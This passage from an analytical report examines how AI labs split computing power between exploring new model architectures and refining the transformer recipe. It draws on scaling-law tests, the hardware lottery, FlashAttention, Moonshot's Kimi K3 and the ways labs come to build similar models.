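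The remaining money paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and models that the companies never released. A lab needs many experiments to carry out even the known recipe well, so not all of this spending is necessarily exploration. For example, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared a one-billion-parameter reference model for ArchSpace, a public platform for testing model designs, using the existing design of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Their search for the best learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and batch size (how much text the model processes per step) took 1.6 × 10²² operations. One full training run with the chosen settings takes 1.47 × 10²¹, or 9% as much. That is close to OpenAI's ratio, even though the search tested no new designs.

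The share of spending that goes to final runs therefore doesn't measure how much a lab explores, though total spending does indicate what a lab could afford to try. DeepSeek V3's final run cost $5.6 million, about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. OpenAI could have trained several unfamiliar designs at that scale with little effect on its budget, but it has not disclosed whether it did.

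OpenAI still spends billions of dollars on computing for research while serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research and development took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, down from roughly three quarters in 2024. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts the research half of the 2025 budget at about $8 billion.

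### How OpenAI ranks its projects

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 researchers at the time, fewer than two per project on average. Chen finds it hardest to tell a team that its project will get no chips. He also says that OpenAI uses more computing power for exploration than for training its final models. That is consistent with Epoch's estimate if exploration includes every experiment, but he gives no figure for exploration in March's narrower sense.

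By June 2026 the company was concentrating on fewer ideas. In Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen describes three research organisations: one for pretraining, one for reinforcement learning, and one for alignment and the rest of post-training. Each contributes perhaps three to five large bets to the research plan, or 9 to 15 in total, which receive large blocks of computing power. Managers also get flexible pools of chips for ideas they believe in. Chen says some core parts of the plan began with individual researchers who had strong evidence for an idea that nobody in charge was promoting.

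The three organisations match the stages of the common recipe. Each also looks for ideas that would scale differently, but a proposal to replace pretraining would not clearly belong to any of them. OpenAI's reasoning models show how a new idea can still succeed. Chen recalls colleagues asking why they should do something else when they had "a machine that works", and he credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to push ahead. Ranking projects by recent results would probably have put this one low, so its survival depended on a few senior people.

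Chen now thinks there are probably few new bets left to make before models can do research by themselves. If he is right, OpenAI has less reason to explore today, because the fastest way to new ideas may be to improve the current models until they can find them. Five weeks before Tworek announced his departure, Chen told Core Memory that exploratory research had always been at OpenAI's core. He had a reason to present the company as adventurous, since it was competing with Meta for researchers.

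Comparable accounts from other leading labs are hard to find. Anthropic lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measures it wants the public to be able to follow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment and protecting its model weights. So safety work competes for the same people and chips as the other two kinds of research. Google's papers on Griffin, Titans and text diffusion show that it explores new ideas, but they don't report how much effort it puts into them or how it decides which projects to continue.

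Large labs may well find more new ideas than small ones but be slower to risk a flagship model on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that labs with huge training runs may stick to proven methods because a failed run would cost them more, while a shortage of chips pushes smaller labs to try risky ways of saving computation. It cites DeepSeek's compressed attention and GRPO as examples. However, the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which could afford the experiments.

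### The test an idea has to pass

Labs try a new design on small models before committing a full training run to it. The closed labs keep their procedures secret, but ArchSpace uses a method that Wang and colleagues describe as standard in industry.

The researcher first trains the new design and an established baseline on the same data, with budgets of 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. The researcher then fits each design's results to the simplified scaling law L = E + A/Cᵅ, where L is the loss, C is the budget and E is the loss that no amount of computation removes. If the new design's curve is lower, the researcher trains a billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, followed by 10 billion tokens of longer texts, and compares its benchmark scores with the baseline's.

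Testing at five budgets is much better than testing at a single size, because it can reveal that one design improves faster than another. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found, a hundredfold increase in computation would cut the removable loss by 35% for a transformer and 27% for an LSTM. The five budgets span exactly that hundredfold range, so the tests would probably have shown the transformer's advantage. Exponents of 0.093 and 0.088 would give cuts of 35% and 33%, which are much harder to tell apart.

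Wang and colleagues' fitted laws predicted loss to within 0.5% for models trained with up to about ten times the ladder's largest budget. For the billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, which was trained on far more text for its size, the prediction was 1.5% too high. Errors this small still matter because the gains researchers look for are also small. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.5% is 0.0125, while switching to Moonshot's KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in the AliceAI trials. The ladder's largest budget is also only 1/37,000 of what DeepSeek V3 took to train, so a frontier lab would need more and larger steps before trusting the result.

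Even a carefully chosen trial can mislead researchers if they stop it early. Wang and colleagues trained 11 versions of the billion-parameter model that differed only in learning rate and batch size. In the last fifth of training, the learning rate fell and the loss dropped sharply. The version that led before this phase finished last, and the one that finished first had been eighth.

#### Why the test favours small changes

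ArchSpace offers three versions of the first stage, depending on how much of the baseline the new design can reuse. The table shows what each version requires. The costs assume $2 per H100-hour and chips running at a quarter of their maximum speed.

| What the researcher searches for | Training runs | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, all settings come from the baseline | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $300 |
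| Best model size for each budget | 20–30 | 6–9 × 10²⁰ | $1,300–1,900 |
| Model size, learning rate and batch size | 320–480 | 0.9–1.4 × 10²² | $21,000–31,000 |

A new way of normalising vectors can probably use the baseline's settings. A new kind of recurrent network may need very different ones, so a fair test requires the full search, which costs 64 to 96 times as much. A frontier lab can easily pay $31,000. But if the cheapest test at the lab's own scale cost $1 million, the full search would cost $64 million to $96 million, enough to test dozens of small changes.

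Skipping the search for training settings makes the result hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues tuned their settings for the Qwen3.5 design and reused them unchanged for OLMo3, which has window layers where Qwen3.5 has linear attention. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, the Qwen3.5 model scored 57.0 with inputs of 64,000 tokens and the OLMo3 model scored 36.1. The OLMo3 model was also trained with 16% less computation. Either the design or the reused settings could account for most of that gap, and Wang and colleagues sensibly avoid ranking the two designs.

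Judging ideas by next-token loss excludes others altogether. JEPA predicts vectors, so it has no next-token loss to compare. Text diffusion learns from a different objective, so its loss can understate the quality of its finished answers. A model that keeps learning after release might show its advantage only weeks after the test ends.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later. 机器之心 gives figures from Kaplan's post that compare loss with scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, so a lab that judged ideas only by pretraining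 loss would have chosen it over o1.

#### Who gets noticed

University groups have the most trouble passing such tests, because they can rarely afford a series of runs at different sizes. Wang and colleagues surveyed 2,919 papers on language-model architecture from November 2023 to October 2026. About a third came only from universities and independent researchers, and those papers received less than 10% of the citations. On average, papers with industry involvement were therefore cited at least four times as often as those without it.

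This doesn't prove that labs overlook good ideas. The industry group includes any paper with at least one author from a company, a government body or an independent institute, and its papers may get more citations because they contain better evidence. But if a university group tests an idea only on one small model, a lab can't tell from the paper whether the idea would work in a large one. The lab would have to repeat the work, and it has hundreds of its own projects waiting for chips. ArchSpace tries to reduce this problem by publishing its baselines, fitted laws, training settings and records of failed trials. That should help academics most with designs that resemble Qwen3.5 or OLMo3.

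### When a good gamble doesn't pay

A lab might avoid exploration even if it could judge every idea perfectly. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a lab has room for one more project this year. A refinement of the recipe is certain to make training 5% more efficient. A new design has a 10% chance of doubling efficiency and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Because efficiency gains multiply, it makes sense to compare the logarithms:

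Refinement: ln 1.05 = 0.049

New design: 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.069

The new design is the better choice, although it will probably fail. Now suppose that rivals copy a successful design after four months, about as long as DeepSeek took to follow o1-preview with R1. The lab keeps its more efficient method for the rest of the year, but it no longer has an advantage over its competitors. If only the months in the lead count, the value is

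4/12 × 0.069 = 0.023

which is less than half the value of the refinement. To break even, the lab would have to stay ahead for eight and a half months, or the chance of success would have to be 21%.

The new design is still by far the better project for the industry as a whole. If there are five labs, one benefits for twelve months and the other four for eight months each, so their combined expected gain is 0.25. The lab that takes the risk gets less than a tenth of that as a competitive advantage.

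This result depends on the refinement staying secret. If rivals also copied it after four months, its value would fall to 0.016 and the new design would again be worth more. Breakthroughs may spread faster, since everyone notices a new kind of model, while customers can't see that a lab has improved its learning rate. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. But refinements also leak when researchers change jobs or gossip, and open-weight labs publish many of theirs.

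Copying also takes time and money. Epoch notes that even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run. Followers should still need fewer experiments than leaders, and so spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. In Denain and Wu's estimates, MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

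#### What the example leaves out

A breakthrough can keep benefiting a lab after rivals copy it. It attracts researchers and customers, and Chen argues that the lab that finds a new paradigm understands the surrounding ideas better and can shape what comes next. To make up the difference in the example, these benefits would have to be worth as much as an additional 29% efficiency advantage for the whole year. That seems possible for something as important as reasoning models, but the benefits are hard to estimate in advance, so managers can easily leave them out when comparing projects. Failed attempts also have some value, since they can show other teams what not to try.

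The example also treats all efficiency gains alike, whereas competing labs care about their rank. March pointed out in 1991 that in a contest with many competitors, the winner is likely to be someone whose results vary a lot, so a risky strategy can beat one with a better average. Suppose a lab's training is 30% less efficient than the leader's. A 5% gain would leave it behind, while doubling its efficiency would put it well ahead. A trailing lab should therefore explore more than the leader, unless it can catch up by copying. Meta had that option after Llama 4, and it rebuilt its language models with the common recipe.

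### Whether AI will make exploration cheaper

If models can run research themselves, a lab might be able to test many more unlikely ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this ability, which is how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The benchmark has eight research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one H100. The tested model only proposes experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and limits.

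Claude Opus 5.5 used chip time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. It could typically match in about 17 hours what an expert achieved in 40, at roughly a thirtieth of the expert's cost. The estimate is based on only eight tasks, so the true factor could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

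The quality of models' final results has improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reach a good answer. Measured by score alone, regardless of chip time, the best models' results have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also have quick feedback, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems in advance. A researcher exploring new ideas has to decide which problem is worth months of work, often without an early sign of success.

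There is less evidence about that kind of judgement. In TASTE, a benchmark from Anthropic, models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 reached 60% with maximum reasoning effort, while guessing would give 50%. The result suggests that models were much further behind people at choosing a research direction than at choosing the next experiment, although the benchmark covers safety proposals rather than new architectures.

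Cheaper experiments would help even without better judgement. A lab that can afford ten independent trials, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of at least one success. With 2.3 times the efficiency, it could afford 23 trials, raising that chance to 91%. But refinements would get cheaper by the same factor, so the lab might do more of those instead. AI could favour exploration in particular by taking over the work that makes unfamiliar designs expensive to test, such as searching for their settings or writing fast code for their unusual layers.

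Chips would still limit how many ideas a lab can try. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes reinforcement learning, though the strongest models may have taken more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at a quarter of their maximum speed, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four days. Yet Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would have to share those chips, so a manager would still have to rank their projects.

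Labs can also find better algorithms without exploration, since the term covers small refinements as well as new paradigms. Pretraining, the oldest part of the recipe, has recently begun to improve faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its own code fell at a rate of about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and 0.156 per year since then. The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on different text, fell from 0.250 for a model in April 2026 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. If refinements explain the faster improvement, a lab now gives up more progress than it did in 2025 when it moves chips and researchers to an unproven idea. The cause could also be an undisclosed change to the architecture or the training method, in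 which case the labs' exploration has already produced gains that outsiders can't trace to it.

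## Best design or accumulated investment: the explanations tested

Researchers have been improving the transformer for nine years, so a new design that loses to it in a lab's test may be worse, or may only have had less work put into it. Similarly, labs may agree on the transformer because it performs best at large scale, or because chips, software and skills have developed around it, so that every alternative starts at a disadvantage.

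### The hardware lottery and dominant designs

Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had developed its basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them slowly. Most of the field worked on other approaches until around 2012, when graphics processors made the methods much faster to run. In 2012, a Google system that learned to recognise cats used 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

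Capsule networks may have lost what Hooker calls the hardware lottery. They group artificial neurons to track how the parts of an object fit together, but their computations don't reduce to a simple chain of matrix multiplications, so they run badly on AI chips. Hooker expects it to become "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path" as chips become more specialised.

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the resulting loop on the blog Computer Architecture Today. Chips multiply matrices very fast, so researchers choose methods that consist of matrix multiplications. Those methods succeed, and companies design the next chips for them. Other kinds of hardware have no users because no software supports them, and nobody writes that software because there are no users.

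Economists have studied similar loops in other industries. In the 1970s William Abernathy and James Utterback described how firms in an industry settle on a dominant design and then compete on components and production costs instead of the basic concept. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 that the winning design need not be the best one. Suppose design A is worth 10 to a user and design B is worth 12, and each earlier user adds 1 to a design's value through shared tools and experience. If the first three users happen to choose A, the fourth would get 13 from A and only 12 from B, so the fourth and everyone after choose A.

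Labs share the transformer's outline and compete on the parts, so it looks like a dominant design. But they would do the same if it were simply the best design.

### FlashAttention

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, is the clearest example of accumulated software work. A straightforward program for attention calculates the weight of every token for every other token and writes the results to the chip's main memory. A text of 100,000 tokens produces 10 billion weights, or 20 GB, per head. The chip then spends much of its time moving these numbers.

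FlashAttention never stores the full set of weights. It loads the keys and values in blocks that fit into the chip's small, fast memory, and keeps only three running results for each query. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlyWheel*, set out the steps. For each block with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, the program computes

m′ = max(m, largest new score)

l ← eᵐ⁻ᵐ′ l + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′)

o ← eᵐ⁻ᵐ′ o + Σ exp(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ

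Here m is the largest score so far, l is the sum of the weights and o is the weighted sum of the values. After the last block, the output is o/l. Without subtracting the maximum, a score of 100 would give e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for a 32-bit number.

Suppose the first block has one token with score 2 and value 10, and the second has one with score 3 and value 20. After the first block, m = 2, l = 1 and o = 10. The second block raises the maximum to 3, so the program multiplies the old l and o by e⁻¹, or 0.368, before adding the new token's 1 and 20. That gives l = 1.368 and o = 23.68. The output, o/l, is 17.3, the same as ordinary softmax attention gives.

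Later versions of FlashAttention used more of the capacity of Nvidia's chips. FlashAttention-3 runs matrix multiplications and softmax steps at the same time and reaches 75% of an H100's peak speed. This work on softmax attention made full attention practical for longer texts, which reduced the need for a substitute. But programmers can do similar work for rival architectures, and Dao himself went on to develop Mamba with Albert Gu.

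Much of this work is also tied to one kind of chip. In tests on Google's TPU v6e, Bao and colleagues found that two leading programs for softmax attention reached only 18–53% and 35–73% of the chip's practical limit. TPUs are faster at matrix multiplications than at the steps between them, and a trick from FlashAttention-4 that skips some of those steps needed so much extra bookkeeping that it saved nothing. Three researchers at New York University and one at Google then wrote new code for TPUs that ran softmax attention up to 1.8 times as fast as the better of the two programs, and Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, up to 3.6 times as fast as the best existing code. The larger gain for Gated DeltaNet suggests that programmers had put less effort into it, which fits Hooker's account.

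### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument on the other side is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which predates Hooker's essay. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case, built-in knowledge helped at first but progress then levelled off, while search and learning kept improving as computers got faster.

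The essay doesn't mention the transformer, but its argument applies. An LSTM has to condense a text as it processes it. Attention relies on fewer assumptions about what will matter later and uses more computation to determine it. On this view, the transformer won because it makes better use of a growing supply of computation.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Sutton attributes the chess victory to search with "special hardware and software", so even that victory depended on machines that suited the method. Perhaps the method that uses the most computation wins, and chip designers largely determine which methods can use that much.

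### What would tell them apart

The simplified scaling law helps to separate a better design from a better-supported one. A lab pays for chip-hours, H, but its code uses only a fraction u of the chips' speed, so the amount of computation is proportional to uH:

L = E + A / (uH)ᵅ

Poor software lowers u. If the code for a new design ran at 18% of a chip's limit and the transformer's ran at 75%, the new design would need 4.2 times as many chip-hours to reach the same loss. That factor would be about the same for small and large models, and it would shrink as programmers improved the code. A design with a smaller exponent α has a disadvantage that grows with scale and shows up even when researchers count operations instead of chip-hours.

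Software can still hide a modest improvement. A design that needs 20% fewer operations but runs them at half the speed takes 1.6 times as many chip-hours, so a lab that looks only at cost will reject it.

#### The LSTM

The LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured it in operations, so idle chips can't explain it.

A "retro" transformer, which lacked most of the later refinements, scaled almost as well as the modern one. This suggests that the transformer's scaling exponent owes little to years of investment in tuning. The transformer also displaced the LSTM despite existing investment in it. Google's translation service ran on LSTMs in 2017, and Nvidia had been supplying optimised LSTM code since 2016. That investment was tiny, though, compared with what companies have since put into transformers.

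Hardware affected which designs could compete, since the transformer would have been much less useful without parallel chips. But the transformer also beat ConvS2S, a convolutional network that suited the same chips.

#### MiniMax and Moonshot

MiniMax's return to full attention fits both explanations, because weaker reasoning at large scale would be a fault in the design and immature software reflects a lack of investment. The software problem had become much smaller by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3.

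K3 shows how much work a new kind of layer requires. Moonshot wrote special code for its linear attention, Kimi Delta Attention, and changed the formula to suit the chips. The fast code handles 16 tokens together and divides by the product of their fading factors. In the earlier test model, a row of the memory could fade almost to zero in one step. A factor that small could make the result too large to store, so the code handled some blocks with slower arithmetic. For K3, codepointer explains, Moonshot keeps every factor above e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, so the product over 16 tokens can't fall below e⁻⁸⁰. Dividing by it gives at most about 6 × 10³⁴, which fits within the chip's 16-bit format, so the matrix units can do all the arithmetic.

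Prefix caching also needed new code. Without prefix caching, the server would have to process 101 times as much text for a typical programming request with 4,000 new tokens and 400,000 tokens of history.

A company much smaller than OpenAI or Google could still pay these costs, and they are falling because AI models now write this kind of code. Moonshot AI says an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level code late in the project. However, codepointer notes that Moonshot has not published its fast code for training and generating text, so a lab that wanted to copy K3 would have to write some of it itself.

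K3's performance counts against the idea that full attention in every layer is far superior. K3 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers, yet its index score was within three points of Claude Fable 5's. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, it scored 91.2 when it condensed its history after 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything up to a million. These results give little support to Sutton's argument, which could explain linear attention doing either well or badly. Linear attention gives more weight to recent text, a built-in assumption that, on his argument, should become a handicap as models grow. But it also frees computation for other uses, which Sutton would favour.

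All of these experiments leave part of the hardware lottery untested. Linear attention became competitive only after researchers had rewritten it as matrix multiplications, so K3 had to fit the existing chips too. The experiments show that labs can replace parts of the transformer with other methods based on matrix multiplication, but not whether a design that needs entirely different hardware would be better, because nobody has built the chips to test one at scale.

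*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion may have lost the hardware lottery. This is a poor example, since most text diffusion models consist of transformer layers and so suit the same chips as other transformers. Capsule networks are a better example, though there is no evidence that they would have worked well for language.

### How much the architecture affects behaviour

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared architectures directly. They trained six versions each of a transformer, a Mamba model and RWKV, a modern recurrent network, using a different random starting point for each version. All 18 models had 130 to 169 million parameters and trained on the same texts in the same order, about 2 billion tokens in total.

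The models learned in similar phases. Their predictions first reflected how common each word is, then which word usually follows the previous one, then longer sequences. From training step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when the models had different architectures.

The test was an easy one for a recurrent network, so the result is weak evidence that architecture hardly matters. Each word appeared in a single sentence, so the models never had to use distant context, which LSTMs handle less well. High correlations are also easy to get when simple statistics determine most of the answer. Two weather forecasters will agree closely over a year because both know that summer is warmer than winter, yet one may be much better at predicting storms. In Michaelov and colleagues' study, word frequency, common word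 sequences and similarity of meaning explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

If several architectures learn nearly the same things from the same data, labs will choose between them on cost, which depends heavily on software. This makes accumulated investment a more plausible reason for small differences in what labs choose, but it doesn't explain the transformer's large and growing lead over the LSTM.

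#### Whether different labs' models produce similar text

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) gave ten models 44 prompts from an online writing forum and compared their stories with those of human users. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In each comparison, a judge read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar plot.

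When the first story came from a model, people choosing between a human's story and another model's picked the other model's in 51 of 56 judgements. An automated comparison of all ten models gave similar results. But the models are not interchangeable. When people chose between a second story by the same model and one by a different model, they picked the same model's in 32 of 36 judgements.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found a similar mixture with a very different method. They collected 74.9 million ratings from ten open-weight models, covering more than 100,000 words and qualities such as how pleasant or concrete each word is. On average, 32.1% of the variation in ratings came from differences between words that the models agreed on, and 16.9% came from particular models rating particular words differently. Most of the rest was random variation or a general tendency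 to give high or low ratings. The model-specific share was only 4.8% for pleasantness but 34% for whether a word seems masculine or feminine.

Shared methods therefore seem to make models' outputs more alike without removing the differences. The architecture is probably not the main reason for the similarity. All four companies named above train on large amounts of public web text, which now includes text written by one another's models, and then train their models to give answers that people like. In Michaelov and colleagues' experiment, three different architectures made similar predictions after training on the same data. Kriegmair and Wulff's ten models included two hybrids that combine attention with Mamba-2, and each of the ten had its own consistent pattern.

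### Why labs become more alike

Knowledge moves between labs when researchers change jobs. Noam Shazeer, a technical co-leader of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* reports that he will lead research on AI architecture. Google had brought Shazeer and his team back from the chatbot company Character.AI less than two years earlier in a deal worth $2.7 billion. A month before Shazeer's move to OpenAI, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic.

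Few people have influenced the common design more than Shazeer. He is one of the transformer's eight inventors, introduced multi-query attention and SwiGLU, and led an early paper on mixture of experts. At OpenAI he can't use Google's code, but he knows which ideas Google tried for Gemini and which failed, and that knowledge could save OpenAI many experiments.

Shazeer's appointment also shows that OpenAI doesn't regard the architecture as settled. According to 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, his job is to explore new architectures and develop the transformer further. If he finds something better, a researcher who later leaves OpenAI may take that knowledge to a rival.

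Published papers and open weights spread ideas even faster, although labs often have to adapt what they copy. Moonshot's K3, for example, balances its experts with biases, as DeepSeek's models do. DeepSeek moves each bias by a fixed amount at every step, but codepointer explains that with K3's 896 experts this was either too slow or overshot the target, so Moonshot calculates each bias from the scores in the latest batch. Two models described as having the same component can therefore implement it differently.

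Shared benchmarks encourage labs to develop the same abilities. Moonshot AI's launch announcement for K3 compares the model with Claude and GPT on tests of programming, web search and office work that other labs also use. A lab whose model does something unusual has no established test to demonstrate it.

Customers add to the pressure because they can change models easily. Moonshot trained K3 to work inside several companies' programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a programmer can keep the tool and replace the model. K3's list price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written is less than half that of Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot warns, however, that K3 can become very unstable if it takes over a session another model started. Customers don't care which architecture they are using, so a lab that falls behind for a year while it develops a new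 one could still lose many of them.

### Why differences remain

Chips affect how labs build their models more than which basic design they choose. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's graphics processors are both well suited to the transformer's large matrix multiplications, and the efficient form of attention that DeepSeek developed while short of chips was also useful to rivals that had more.

Data and revenue have more influence on what a lab trains its models to do, such as understanding video at Google and programming at Anthropic. Neither company needed a new architecture for its speciality.

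Leaders' beliefs matter most when the evidence is still weak, as it was for reasoning models at OpenAI and for JEPA at Meta. A lab with different leaders but the same chips and data could well have made the opposite choice in either case.

The table compares the cases. The causes are the most likely ones, and few of them are certain.

| Case | What was shared | What differed | Likely cause | Did rivals copy it? |
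|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Attention, already used in some recurrent translators | No recurrence | Better use of context, and a good fit with parallel chips | Yes, almost all |
| MiniMax M2 | Mixture of experts, reinforcement learning | Return to full attention | Doubts about reasoning at scale, immature software | No, Moonshot and Qwen kept linear attention |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | DeepSeek's compressed attention and small experts | Linear attention in three quarters of the layers | Less computation and memory for long inputs | In part, by some smaller models |
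| DeepSeek | Attention in every layer | Compressed and sparse attention | Cost of long texts, made urgent by scarce chips | Yes, within 5 to 14 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | Transformer and pretraining | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | Leaders' belief in the idea | Yes, within 2 to 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Mixture-of-experts transformer | Million-token inputs, many media | Products, data, possibly its own chips | Yes for long inputs, after 14 months |
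| Anthropic | Probably a transformer; reinforcement learning | Focus on coding agents | Business customers | Yes, and the gap has narrowed |
| Meta's JEPA | Vision transformers | Predicts representations | LeCun's beliefs | No sign of it in rivals' main models |
| New companies | Often transformer layers | Training objective, learning after release | Founders' beliefs, few or no customers | Google has tried text diffusion; little else to copy yet |

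The ideas that spread fastest let labs keep the models they already had. DeepSeek added both reasoning and sparse attention to existing models with a small fraction of the training that V3 had taken. A lab that wanted to adopt JEPA would need new training methods and could not reuse most of its language model. Past investment therefore gives labs a reason to prefer additions to replacements, even when they are free to choose any design. Another reason is that additions are much easier to test.
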